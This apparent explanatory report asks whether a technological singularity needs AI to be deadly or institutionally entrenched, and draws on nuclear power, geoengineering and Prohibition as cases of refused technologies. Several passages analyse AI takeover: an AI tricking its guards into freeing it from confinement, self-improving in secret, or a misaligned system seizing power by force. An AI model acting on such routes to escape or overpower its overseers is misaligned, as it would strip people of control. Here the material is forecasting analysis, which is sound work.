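# Does a technological singularity require AI to become physically deadly or to win deep institutional support?

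## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a period in which AI-driven change becomes so fast that earlier trends and institutions no longer guide what happens. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function's value is undefined, and from physics, where the known laws break down at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and a point beyond which human affairs, as people know them, could not continue.

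In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's technology had hacked another firm on its own. In November, Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders saw a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. Some forecasters, however, think a singularity cannot happen against society's will. Who is right depends a good deal on which of the word's several meanings is used.

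### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good named this an intelligence explosion, a phrase still used in much the same sense for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises ever faster. His best-known line is that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", but quotations often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

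Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He cared less about the speed of the change than about its unpredictability. Novelists who tried to extrapolate honestly were running into "an opaque wall across the future", because nobody can write the plans of a mind much better than their own. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds there would be no singularity, only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

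Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent a singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he thought progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it merely lets another get there first. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view that society holds a veto. Vinge's governments continue because they would lose too much by stopping, and institutions in that position are one of the two conditions under which the veto view allows a singularity. The remaining disagreement is over whether frightened rivals could ever stop together.

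The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come around 2045. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* defined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, according to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011). In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached the date mostly by extrapolating the price of computer hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of that time. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date and insists that the word "singularity" is a metaphor. He argues that no rate of change becomes infinite and that people who have merged with their machines will adapt quickly enough.

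These are three different ideas, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. If technology follows smooth curves, as Kurzweil holds, people can predict arrival dates decades ahead, but such predictions are impossible if the future beyond superhuman minds is unknowable, as Vinge holds. And if machines really can keep designing better machines, as Good proposed, progress will be faster than Kurzweil's curves allow.

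### How fast an explosion would be

Good's loop does not by itself settle the speed. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple model in which the growth of knowledge, X, depends on how much knowledge already exists:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

Here g sets the pace of growth, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps in finding more. If φ equals 1, X grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as knowledge accumulates. If φ is above 1, the percentage rises with each gain, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if φ = 2, X starts at 1 and g = 0.1 per year, then X(t) = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and infinite at ten. Exponential growth with the same g would multiply X by only about 2.7 over those ten years. Nothing real becomes infinite,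 but Sandberg argues that such a model can fit well for a time and then fail, and that the failure may mark a change of regime.

The passage through such a period is usually called a takeoff. It is the transition, at any speed, from roughly human-level AI to a world transformed by far more capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by month 17.9 and approaches infinity at month 18.

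In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified numbers like these. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity only by spending much more money and employing many more people, as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Fast growth also tends to level off. A well-known 1960 model fitted the world's population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but by that year population growth had slowed instead.

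That dispute is about whether the loop can run for long. People on either side can still ask what would happen outside the laboratory if the loop did run.

### Three events under one name

Fast capability growth inside laboratories is the event closest to what Good described. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides this growth into three versions by what AI has to improve. In the fastest, AI improves only software, and the time lags are short because each round requires only training a new model. The second also requires better chip designs. The slowest requires both better chip designs and more chip factories, which take a long time to build.

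Explosive economic growth is a separate concept. According to figures in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, world output took 19 years to double in the period up to 2019, and its fastest doubling on record took 15. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy would double about once a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages, in which AI directs human workers, then robots staff the factories, then machines build at very small scales. In this account, physical growth starts after the intelligence explosion and is slower, though doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days.

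The last event is that humans lose control of what happens. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, calls this the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could happen without a robot army. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI systems might take power, or that people might give it to them because the systems are useful, as when a military gives them control of its drones.

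The first of these can happen in laboratories without a similar change in the economy. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions a country's large computing centres and trains a human-level system so big that an hour of its thought costs $10,000. At that price, it would replace very few workers and add little to economic output until it became much cheaper or much more capable.

Fast capability growth also does not have to end human control. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could restrict superhuman devices with rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement was impractical because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually come up with helpful advice that incidentally set it free. But even on Vinge's account, people would remain in control for some time after the machine far surpassed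 them. The key question is how long that period would last.

People can also lose control over the future while economic growth looks ordinary. Kokotajlo observes that by 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was already hard for anyone else to reverse this. World economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. The analogy is loose, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it, but it does show that control can change hands before growth speeds up.

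The claim that a singularity requires either deadly force or deep institutional support is weak if "singularity" means only progress inside laboratories. A company that already has chips and electricity can improve its software in secret, and people who would object may not find out in time. The claim is much more plausible for explosive growth, which needs land, power lines, mines, permits and customers, and so gives many people a chance to refuse. It is also plausible for loss of control, because those who hold power must either give it up or have it taken from them.

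### Capability that exists and capability in use

Much of the argument depends on the difference between an AI system being able to do a job and actually doing it. A model may prepare a company's accounts without error in a test, but to do this for the company it needs access to the ledgers, software compatible with the firm's own, a manager willing to rely on it and someone to take the blame for its mistakes. Davidson's proposed threshold is that AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the work to it would be profitable and an organisation that made this a priority could finish within a year. If the adaptation would take much longer, the task does not count, even if AI could do it in principle.

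Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors through the economy and society, and it has usually been slow. It matters most for a general-purpose technology, which is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, classes AI as a general-purpose technology and reviews earlier upheavals, from writing to the internet. Writing took centuries to spread and printing took decades, and institutions eventually adapted to each. Makrehchi concludes that history contains no true singularity, only rapid transitions that people learned to govern.

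In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue more playfully that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and has been far messier than anyone could have known. Both readings are based on technologies that humans had to develop and install. If AI did that work itself, past diffusion times would be a less reliable guide, at least where no law or rival interest stood in the way.

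Because new capabilities take time to spread, Davidson measures a capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI can do, separately from an impact takeoff, the rise in its effect on the world. Regulation, safety worries or scarce equipment could stretch the impact takeoff over decades even if capabilities rose rapidly. Physical equipment alone is a severe limit. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited AI thinking with today's machines and technology would raise world output only about fourfold. Further growth would require new technology or more physical capital.

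### The claim, and why it matters to forecasters

The claim under study is that no takeoff can transform the economy or end human control while people who can stop it want to. A singularity would therefore require either that AI, or those who wield it, can physically overpower anyone who tries to stop it, or that governments, firms and other major institutions back AI or depend on it so heavily that they will not stop it.

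If this is true, forecasters are mostly looking at the wrong numbers. They usually cite benchmark scores, which are results on standard tests of what a model can do. A record score shows that a capability exists, but not that anyone will allow its use at scale or that those who object could be overridden. Evidence of that would come from politics and weapons: whether legislatures pass and enforce restrictions, whether a ministry or a bank could still work with its AI switched off, and how much lethal force AI systems control. Makrehchi proposes five tests for telling a singularity from ordinary progress, and two of them are social in this way. One is whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, and the other is whether labour markets, schools and law can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

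Economic growth is no substitute. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from economic output to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperature. In both cases the effect arrives after the cause, so the point of no return could come years before growth speeds up.

Political indicators can also be misleading. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulation prevents almost all economic effects from AI until a misaligned system, one whose goals are not those its makers intended, suddenly disempowers humanity by force. That case is consistent with the claim, since the AI wins by force. But a forecaster who watched only the legislatures would have seen restrictions that worked for years, right up to the takeover.

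## The argument that a singularity needs deadly force or deep support

The claim that a takeoff cannot happen against society's will has no canonical statement, and its two halves come from different discussions. People who worry about AI seizing power have long argued over whether it could win by force. The half about support appears in forum discussions about slowing AI down, where people ask why public unease held back genetically modified crops but not fossil fuels, which alarm people at least as much. One answer is that fossil fuels are used throughout the economy and are slow and costly to replace, whereas governments could restrict a new crop without much immediate loss. The argument below joins the two halves. Their combination, the numbered premises and the word "requires" are all reconstruction, not quotation.

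### The premises

1. A takeoff needs chips, electricity, money and permission, and needs them for as long as it lasts.
2. Human institutions control these things.
3. Institutions will withhold them from something that threatens them, unless they cannot or do not want to.
4. They "cannot" only if AI is able to overpower them, and they "do not want to" only if AI has deep support.

Therefore a takeoff requires either the power to overpower or deep support.

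The premise about inputs excludes a takeoff that finishes on what it already has, such as a program on a single computer that rewrites itself into something superhuman overnight. The phrase "for as long as it lasts" is important because some inputs are bought once and others must be supplied continuously. A laboratory can run its chips for years after buying them, so a ban on further sales does not affect the chips it already has, but a utility can cut off its electricity in minutes. If a software takeoff needs two months and no new chips, and a legislature needs a year to pass a law, the legislature's authority over chip sales is of very little use. The outcome then depends on whether someone who can cut off the power knows what is going on inside the laboratory.

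The premise about control rules out an AI that owns its supplies, with mines, power stations and chip factories run by robots it controls. For now, people's control is unusually concentrated, because at several stages of making advanced chips only one or a few companies in the world can do cutting-edge work. Better algorithms would weaken that control. If a training run that fills a computing centre today could later fit on a few desktop machines, restricting the supply of advanced chips would no longer prevent it. Permission also differs from inputs such as power, because a machine can't run without power, but a company can run one without a licence unless somebody enforces the requirement.

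The premise about withholding rules out sleepwalking, in which institutions would refuse if they understood the danger but fail to act. This is an empirical claim about institutions, and it isn't obviously true. In 2014 the United States government paused its funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then resumed the funding in 2017. The economy did not depend on that research, and the researchers could not have resisted by force. AI may be a harder case because the threat arrives gradually. Each model is slightly better than the last, the improvement usually brings something people like, and nobody knows in advance which improvement is the dangerous one. A government may therefore accept every step even if it would reject the whole sequence if offered all at once.

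The last premise too quickly equates "cannot" with being overpowered by force and "do not want to" with deep support. Institutions can also fail to act because they are uninformed, slow, deceived or deadlocked, none of which amounts to being overpowered or giving deep support. The conclusion follows only if such failures never last long enough for a takeoff to succeed.

The argument also treats "institutions" as a single actor. The world's governments and firms control, between them, everything a takeoff needs, but that doesn't mean they can act together. If ninety-nine laboratories stop and one continues, the ninety-nine have not vetoed the takeoff. The argument works only if someone who wants to stop the takeoff has enough control to do it alone or can get enough of the others to join.

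Rivalry between countries makes this harder. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think Vinge's point about competing countries deserves as much attention as the intelligence explosion, and call it a "competition explosion". Under the definitions below, a government that dislikes AI but funds it to keep up with a rival counts as a supporter, because those definitions are based on conduct rather than attitude.

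### What counts as deadly

The deadliness condition holds when AI, or the people using it, can physically overpower anyone who tries to stop it. Killing people is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. An AI might kill a hundred million people with an engineered virus and still fail the condition if the surviving soldiers could walk into its computing centre and pull out the cables. An AI that could ground every aircraft and disable every missile sent against it might meet the condition without killing anyone. A general with an army of obedient drones also meets it, even if the drones have no aims of their own.

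This requires less than a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. An AI that could hold a single valley, with its own power station and chip plant, against any attacker would be deadly in the relevant sense because nobody could stop it, even if it dominated nothing beyond the valley. Whether it could also continue a takeoff from there would depend on what the valley contains.

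Some people expect sufficiently advanced AI to become physically deadly almost automatically. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts expert opinion into three camps, including the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority. If that doctrine is right, a capable enough AI would also be deadly, and the argument about society's will would be of little use to forecasters. The only interesting question would be who builds such an AI first, and when. The argument is useful only if an AI could out-think its opponents and still be unable to beat them.

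Deterrence is hard to classify. Suppose a nuclear-armed state shelters an AI project that its rivals hate. The rivals could bomb the computing centres, but they hold back because they fear retaliation. Strictly speaking, they are able to stop the project, and they don't support it. The sensible choice is to count this as deadliness, since a threat of force protects the project. "Overpower" then has to include "deter", even when the deterrent weapons are decades old and have no AI in them.

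The force condition also applies only to those who try to stop AI, so if nine of the ten most powerful states back it, AI need only be able to beat the tenth. Because partial support reduces the force required, the two conditions can still cover an AI with too little support to go unopposed and too little force to beat the whole world. More carefully stated, the claim is that everyone who could stop a takeoff must be either unwilling to do so or unable to because of force.

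### What counts as support

The support condition holds when governments, firms and other major institutions back AI or depend on it so heavily that they will not stop it. The opposite is a live veto, in which governments, firms or the public are able and willing to ban a technology, cut off its resources or halt it through regulation.

Deep support means more than tolerance. A city may tolerate electric scooters only because it has had no reason to act, then quickly ban them after a few pedestrians get hurt. A supportive institution would keep using AI even when it had a reason to stop. After a serious accident, a supportive ministry would pay for repairs and carry on rather than cancel the contract, and a supportive bank would keep its AI even if a cheaper, less capable substitute became available.

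The argument must distinguish support from a failure to stop AI. If every such failure counts as support, the argument reduces to the claim that a takeoff happens when nobody stops it, which is true but useless. The definition must let an observer determine in advance whether support exists, based on evidence such as budgets, contracts, the lack of a working fallback, and how institutions reacted to earlier failures. The mere fact that AI is still running cannot count as evidence of support.

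Entrenchment differs from support. A technology is entrenched when removing it would cause more disruption than society is willing to accept, which can be true even of a technology that almost everyone resents. Support can also exist without entrenchment. The American government spent enormous sums on the Apollo programme in the 1960s, but when it lost interest after a few landings, daily life went on as before because no hospital or payroll relied on Apollo. The support condition covers both situations, since its wording is "back AI or depend on it". But a forecaster should treat them separately, because a single election can end enthusiasm for a technology but usually not dependence on it.

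Even deep dependence on AI may protect only existing systems, while a takeoff needs new and better ones. A society can keep the systems it has and refuse the next ones, much as some countries kept running their nuclear power stations but almost stopped building new ones. An office that cannot function without this year's model does not need one a thousand times more capable. Entrenchment therefore satisfies the condition only if institutions depend on AI's continued growth. That might happen if firms had borrowed against future progress, or if an army believed that standing still meant defeat. Nuclear arsenals fit the second pattern, since the superpowers kept adding warheads when they could have stopped at many points.

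### Four cases

The first case is an AI that is both deadly and deeply supported. For example, a government might build its tax system, power grid and air defences around AI, with the public's approval. Ten years later the public changes its mind but can no longer control the air defences. In this example, support came first and funded the force. By the time anyone measures deadliness, both conditions hold, and it may be impossible to tell which one kept AI running in a given year. Armies are also among the institutions whose support counts, which is another reason not to treat the two conditions as independent.

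The AI familiar from films is deadly and wins without institutional support. A singularity is harder to achieve this way than the films suggest, because by definition the takeoff has to continue after the victory. Chips wear out, cables break and power stations need fuel, so an AI that destroys the engineers who maintain its hardware along with its opponents ends its own takeoff. It must be able to do the maintenance itself or force people to do it.

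If AI has deep institutional support but no deadly force, soldiers would obey an order to shut it down, but nobody gives the order. Banks, ministries and hospitals have rebuilt themselves around it, the economy doubles every year or two, and a politician who proposed switching it off would get almost no votes. This scenario fits explosive growth very well. It is less clear whether it also counts as losing control, because people keep the legal and physical power to stop the AI, but if nothing would make them use that power, they are close to not having it.

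The remaining case is a takeoff with neither deadly force nor deep support. Suppose a laboratory's AI improves itself in secret for six weeks, with no armed force and no public backing. If it emerges able to overpower the police, the takeoff counts as deadly. The claim should therefore require one of the conditions to hold only by the time somebody would otherwise have stopped the takeoff, and in the first week nobody was trying. A clearer example is a transformation made up of a million small uses of AI. People merely tolerate each use and could easily remove any one of them, but nobody ever removes enough to matter. This meets neither condition as defined above, so if it can lead all the way to a singularity, the claim is false.

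### A law or a rule of thumb

If the claim is meant as a law, a takeoff with neither deadly force nor deep support must be impossible, and one convincing counterexample is enough to refute it. The definitions allow such a takeoff, as the million small uses show. It would have to be impossible because of how quickly institutions notice things and how reliably they act, and such facts have exceptions. Someone could protect the law by counting every case of inaction as "support", but the law would then be true only by definition.

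The claim is more modest and more useful as a rule of thumb that takeoffs without force or deep support are rare, so forecasters should give less weight to any prediction that relies on one. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses permission in roughly this way. In estimating how long very capable AI would take to spread through the economy, it calls regulation "a very strong argument" for a longer gap. It counts AI's ability to install itself as a reason for a shorter one, and expects this to be the dominant consideration once AI reaches superintelligence. Regulation in this reasoning pushes dates back and makes slow outcomes more likely, but regulators don't have to be beaten or won over before anything can happen.

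Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of becoming deadly by some date and, in the other 90% of cases, a 30% chance of having deep support. Thirty percent of 90% is 27%, so the chance that at least one condition holds is 37%. If the claim is a law, the chance of a singularity by that date cannot exceed 37%.

Now suppose that it is only a rule of thumb. Neither condition holds in the remaining 63% of cases, and the forecaster thinks that a takeoff would happen anyway in a tenth of them. That adds 6.3 points, and the cap rises to about 43%. In general,

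cap = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − s)(1 − n)

where d is the chance of deadliness, s is the chance of deep support if AI is not deadly, and n is the chance of a takeoff if neither condition holds. Setting n to zero gives back the law.

These figures are upper limits, because a condition can be met without a singularity following. For example, governments might strongly support AI that stops improving. If only half of the cases that meet a condition produce a singularity, the 37% falls to 18.5%, and adding the 6.3 points gives about 25%.

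With n at zero, doubling the chance of deadliness to 20% raises the cap from 37% to 44%, while doubling the chance of support to 60% raises it to 64%. Support matters more in this example mainly because it started from a higher figure, and someone who fears a fast military breakthrough would start with a higher chance of deadliness. A forecaster who accepts the original 10% and 30% but gives a singularity a 60% chance must, to be consistent, believe that one would occur in more than a third of the cases where neither condition is met. That is a strong opinion about institutional failure, and the forecaster ought to be able to defend it.

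The 30% applies only to cases where AI is not deadly. If it applied to all cases, and every deadly AI also had deep support, the total would be 30% rather than 37%. The odds also depend on the time frame. A ban that holds for twenty years and then collapses lowers the odds of a singularity within those twenty years but may not change the odds over a century.

### A disagreement about history

The obvious source of figures for s and n is the record of earlier technologies, but people read that record very differently. Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, argue that the prominent public debates over transformative AI are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future, and depend much less on technical facts about AI.

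They divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Both groups include people who are certain and people who speak of probabilities. The two groups disagree about whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will overcome the bottlenecks that hold them up. Only the last disagreement bears on the argument about society's will, because that argument already grants that the machines are capable. Society's refusal is also a bottleneck, but research can't get round a determined government as it can a shortage of copper, unless it produces weapons or helps persuade the government to change its mind, which correspond to the argument's two conditions of deadly force and deep support.

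The historical record alone does little to settle the disagreement between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis over whether technological growth will stay exponential. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks successive curves add up to endless exponential growth. Modis thinks the whole sequence is itself an S-curve and that people now stand near its middle. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Modis's method has also produced a poor forecast. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

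Asking experts doesn't remove the problem. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations and relied on surveys instead, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reproduced the same view of history and made it look more scientific. Their suspicion is reasonable, but their study doesn't prove it, because it interprets what prominent people have written and cannot show how much a given respondent's answer owed to Kurzweil. The dispute also isn't entirely a matter of outlook. Whether the premise about inputs is true depends on how much computing power a takeoff needs, which is a technical question with an answer.

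Fisher and Severini are most critical of those who call a transformation inevitable, because that claim requires certainty about every step. Anyone who says that a singularity is impossible without society's consent must be equally certain. Fisher and Severini also argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to think it was. A government that believes nobody can stop AI has a reason to fund it before its rivals do, and in this report's terms, that funding helps to satisfy the support condition. But officials who are confident that nothing can happen without their consent may see no urgency in refusing it.

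A forecaster who compares AI to nuclear power will therefore be more inclined to think that people can stop it by refusing to adopt it than one who compares it to the internet. Like nuclear power, AI frightens people, and its most advanced forms need huge, conspicuous installations. But ordinary firms find it useful within weeks and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy, as with the internet.

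## Whether societies can stop a technology they fear

Nuclear power is a good first test of whether institutions can block a technology, because reactors were useful, well funded and already running when their growth in the United States stopped. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, which was already lower than its earlier projections. The actual share reached about 20% in the late 1980s and stayed near there. It was about 18% in 2025, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency.

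The projection was reasonable when the commission made it. *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974) put the nuclear share at about 5%, but it was climbing fast. Utilities had ordered reactors in two waves, one in 1966 and 1967 and another that peaked in 1973. According to GAO's *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors from later in the decade, reactors made up 9% of American generating capacity but had supplied more than half of the growth in electricity output since 1972. A forecast that extended this trend would have been badly wrong.

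### The regulatory ratchet

American regulators never banned reactors, but they added safety requirements and seldom removed any, a pattern critics call a regulatory ratchet. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, traces how this raised costs. Between 1971 and 1978, the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 to 143. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, keep main and backup systems far enough apart that one fire could not disable both, and shield equipment from fragments of broken machinery. By an industry estimate, such changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

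Many of the changes applied to plants that were already half built, which made them far more expensive. An engineer can easily plan for a pipe to pass through a beam while the design is still on paper. Once the beam is in place, somebody has to cut a hole, add reinforcement or redesign the piping while other crews wait, on a site that could employ 5,000 people. A 1980 study found that workers on these sites lost about 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Delay also meant more interest on the loans and more time for new rules to arrive before the plant opened.

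Nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 raised costs further. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites an analysis of reactors under construction at the time that opened afterwards. Excluding interest, the typical one cost 2.8 times as much as earlier reactors, and it took 2.2 times as long to build.

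The reactors already running did not keep the industry growing. Nuclear output more than doubled by 1990 as utilities finished plants already under construction, but no new American reactor opened between 1996 and 2016, and output was about the same in 2025 as in 2006. The only two American reactors both started and finished this century, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion.

Reactors supplied a fifth of the country's electricity, and that dependence helped keep them open. It gave little reason to build more, since coal and gas could meet new demand. Existing reactors therefore had something like deep support, but it didn't extend to new ones.

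### How much of the decline was a veto

Regulation may get too much of the credit, or the blame, for the decline in reactor construction. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, point out that utilities made about 40% of their reactor cancellations before the accident. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3% after the oil shocks. In 1975 utilities had 35% more capacity than peak demand required, compared with their usual target of 15 to 20%. Interest rates peaked at around 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that borrows for years before it earns anything. Builders had started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. A 1978 law then opened electricity generation to competition, so investors rather than customers began to carry the risk of cost overruns.

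Koomey and Hultman dispute the popular story about Three Mile Island, and much of the tightening of nuclear regulation came before the 1979 accident. IFP cites two attempts to measure regulation's effect on costs. One attributes a 176% rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. The other attributes at least 30% of the increase from 1976 to 1988 to regulation, so up to 70% may have had other causes. Regulators most likely stopped an industry whose customers already had more power stations than they needed, and opponents of AI can't count on its customers being similarly oversupplied.

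Nobody may have chosen this outcome. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a group that researches the future of AI, leaves open whether activists drove up costs on purpose or whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975, merely had no incentive to see nuclear plants built. If the second explanation is right, an institution stopped a major technology without deciding to. People who worry about AI usually fear the reverse, that institutions will accept it without deciding to.

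Other countries did decide whether to use nuclear power, and they reached different decisions. France launched a huge reactor programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of their plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of the German fleet cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and caused 1,100 more early deaths a year from air pollution.

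Each national veto on nuclear power worked at home, but nobody could veto it worldwide, and other countries kept building. Pielke reports that South Korea built one standard design repeatedly, and that its newest reactors cost about 40% less than its first. China's nuclear output rose from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 62% of the American level in 2025.

The American slowdown in nuclear power seems to have held back reactor design everywhere. Countries that build reactors today still use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, is based on a 7-megawatt one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the late 1960s. Other countries can copy a technology much more easily than they can take over inventing it, because invention tends to depend on a few clusters of people, money and suppliers that are hard to rebuild elsewhere.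 A halt in the leading country could therefore slow progress at the frontier of AI even if other countries carried on, though less so if a rival were only months behind.

A veto can also weaken long after it is imposed, for reasons unrelated to the original fear. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the race to build AI is now undermining nuclear regulation.

### What refusal has cost

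Jeffrey Heninger investigated nuclear power as one of three cases in a project for AI Impacts on "resisted technological temptations". These are technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but did not, because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others.

Heninger started from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for American nuclear power. Construction accounts for about 80% of that, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. At that rate, construction would fall to $30 and the total to $60, compared with $70 to $160 for coal power. Heninger settled on a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour over coal and applied it to a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, for a total saving of $16 billion a year. The switch would also avoid about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution.

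The dollar figure depends heavily on South Korea's cost data, which IFP notes nobody has independently audited. If Korean costs were really half the American ones, the price would be $90, and much of the saving could disappear. Replacing gas instead of coal would save almost no money but would still avoid about 2,000 deaths a year.

Geoengineering, which here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, involves much larger sums. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023, the version covering geoengineering), it would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists stopped it at a very early stage. A taboo kept papers on the subject to one or two a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke it. By 2009 there were more than fifty.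 But as of March 2023, neither of the two outdoor experiments proposed since 2010 had taken place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, funding agencies followed their lead, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments.

The opposition partly sustains itself, because governments don't want to use a method whose risks nobody has measured, and opponents prevent the experiments that would measure them. The benefit figure also depends on AI Impacts' judgement that geoengineering is much less risky than letting warming continue, which many of those opponents reject.

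The last case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that using such trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic would have saved $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that they would have brought vaccine approval forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 years of life for each month. Researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial in early 2021, when several vaccines already had approval.

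Ethics committees, which have to approve research on human subjects, were the main obstacle. People blame a committee if a volunteer dies in a trial it allowed, but hardly anyone blames it if thousands die because its refusal delayed a vaccine by a month. A regulator with those incentives can turn down enormous benefits, as long as researchers need its permission.

These totals measure benefits to the world, which are a poor guide to what anyone in a position to act would have gained. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more from a vaccine two months sooner. A large country that paid for geoengineering would have gained perhaps $10 billion a year, a tiny part of the worldwide benefit. By contrast, a company that sells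 access to an AI model collects the revenue itself, and Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by 2023. The cases therefore probably make AI look easier to refuse than it is.

### Bans that failed

A collection of successful refusals can't show how often refusal succeeds. AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted, and someone searching for failed bans could compile a list too. Critics of the collection point out that the technologies missing from it tend to be cheap and easy to hide. For example, a still for making liquor fits in a cellar, while a nuclear reactor takes years to build in public view and needs parts from a handful of suppliers.

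Starting in 1920, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks through a constitutional amendment, the strongest legal basis available. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used records such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness to estimate how much people drank illegally. They estimated that consumption first fell to about 30% of its level before the ban, then rose to 60–70% within several years, while the ban was still in force. Voters and legislators ended the ban in 1933.

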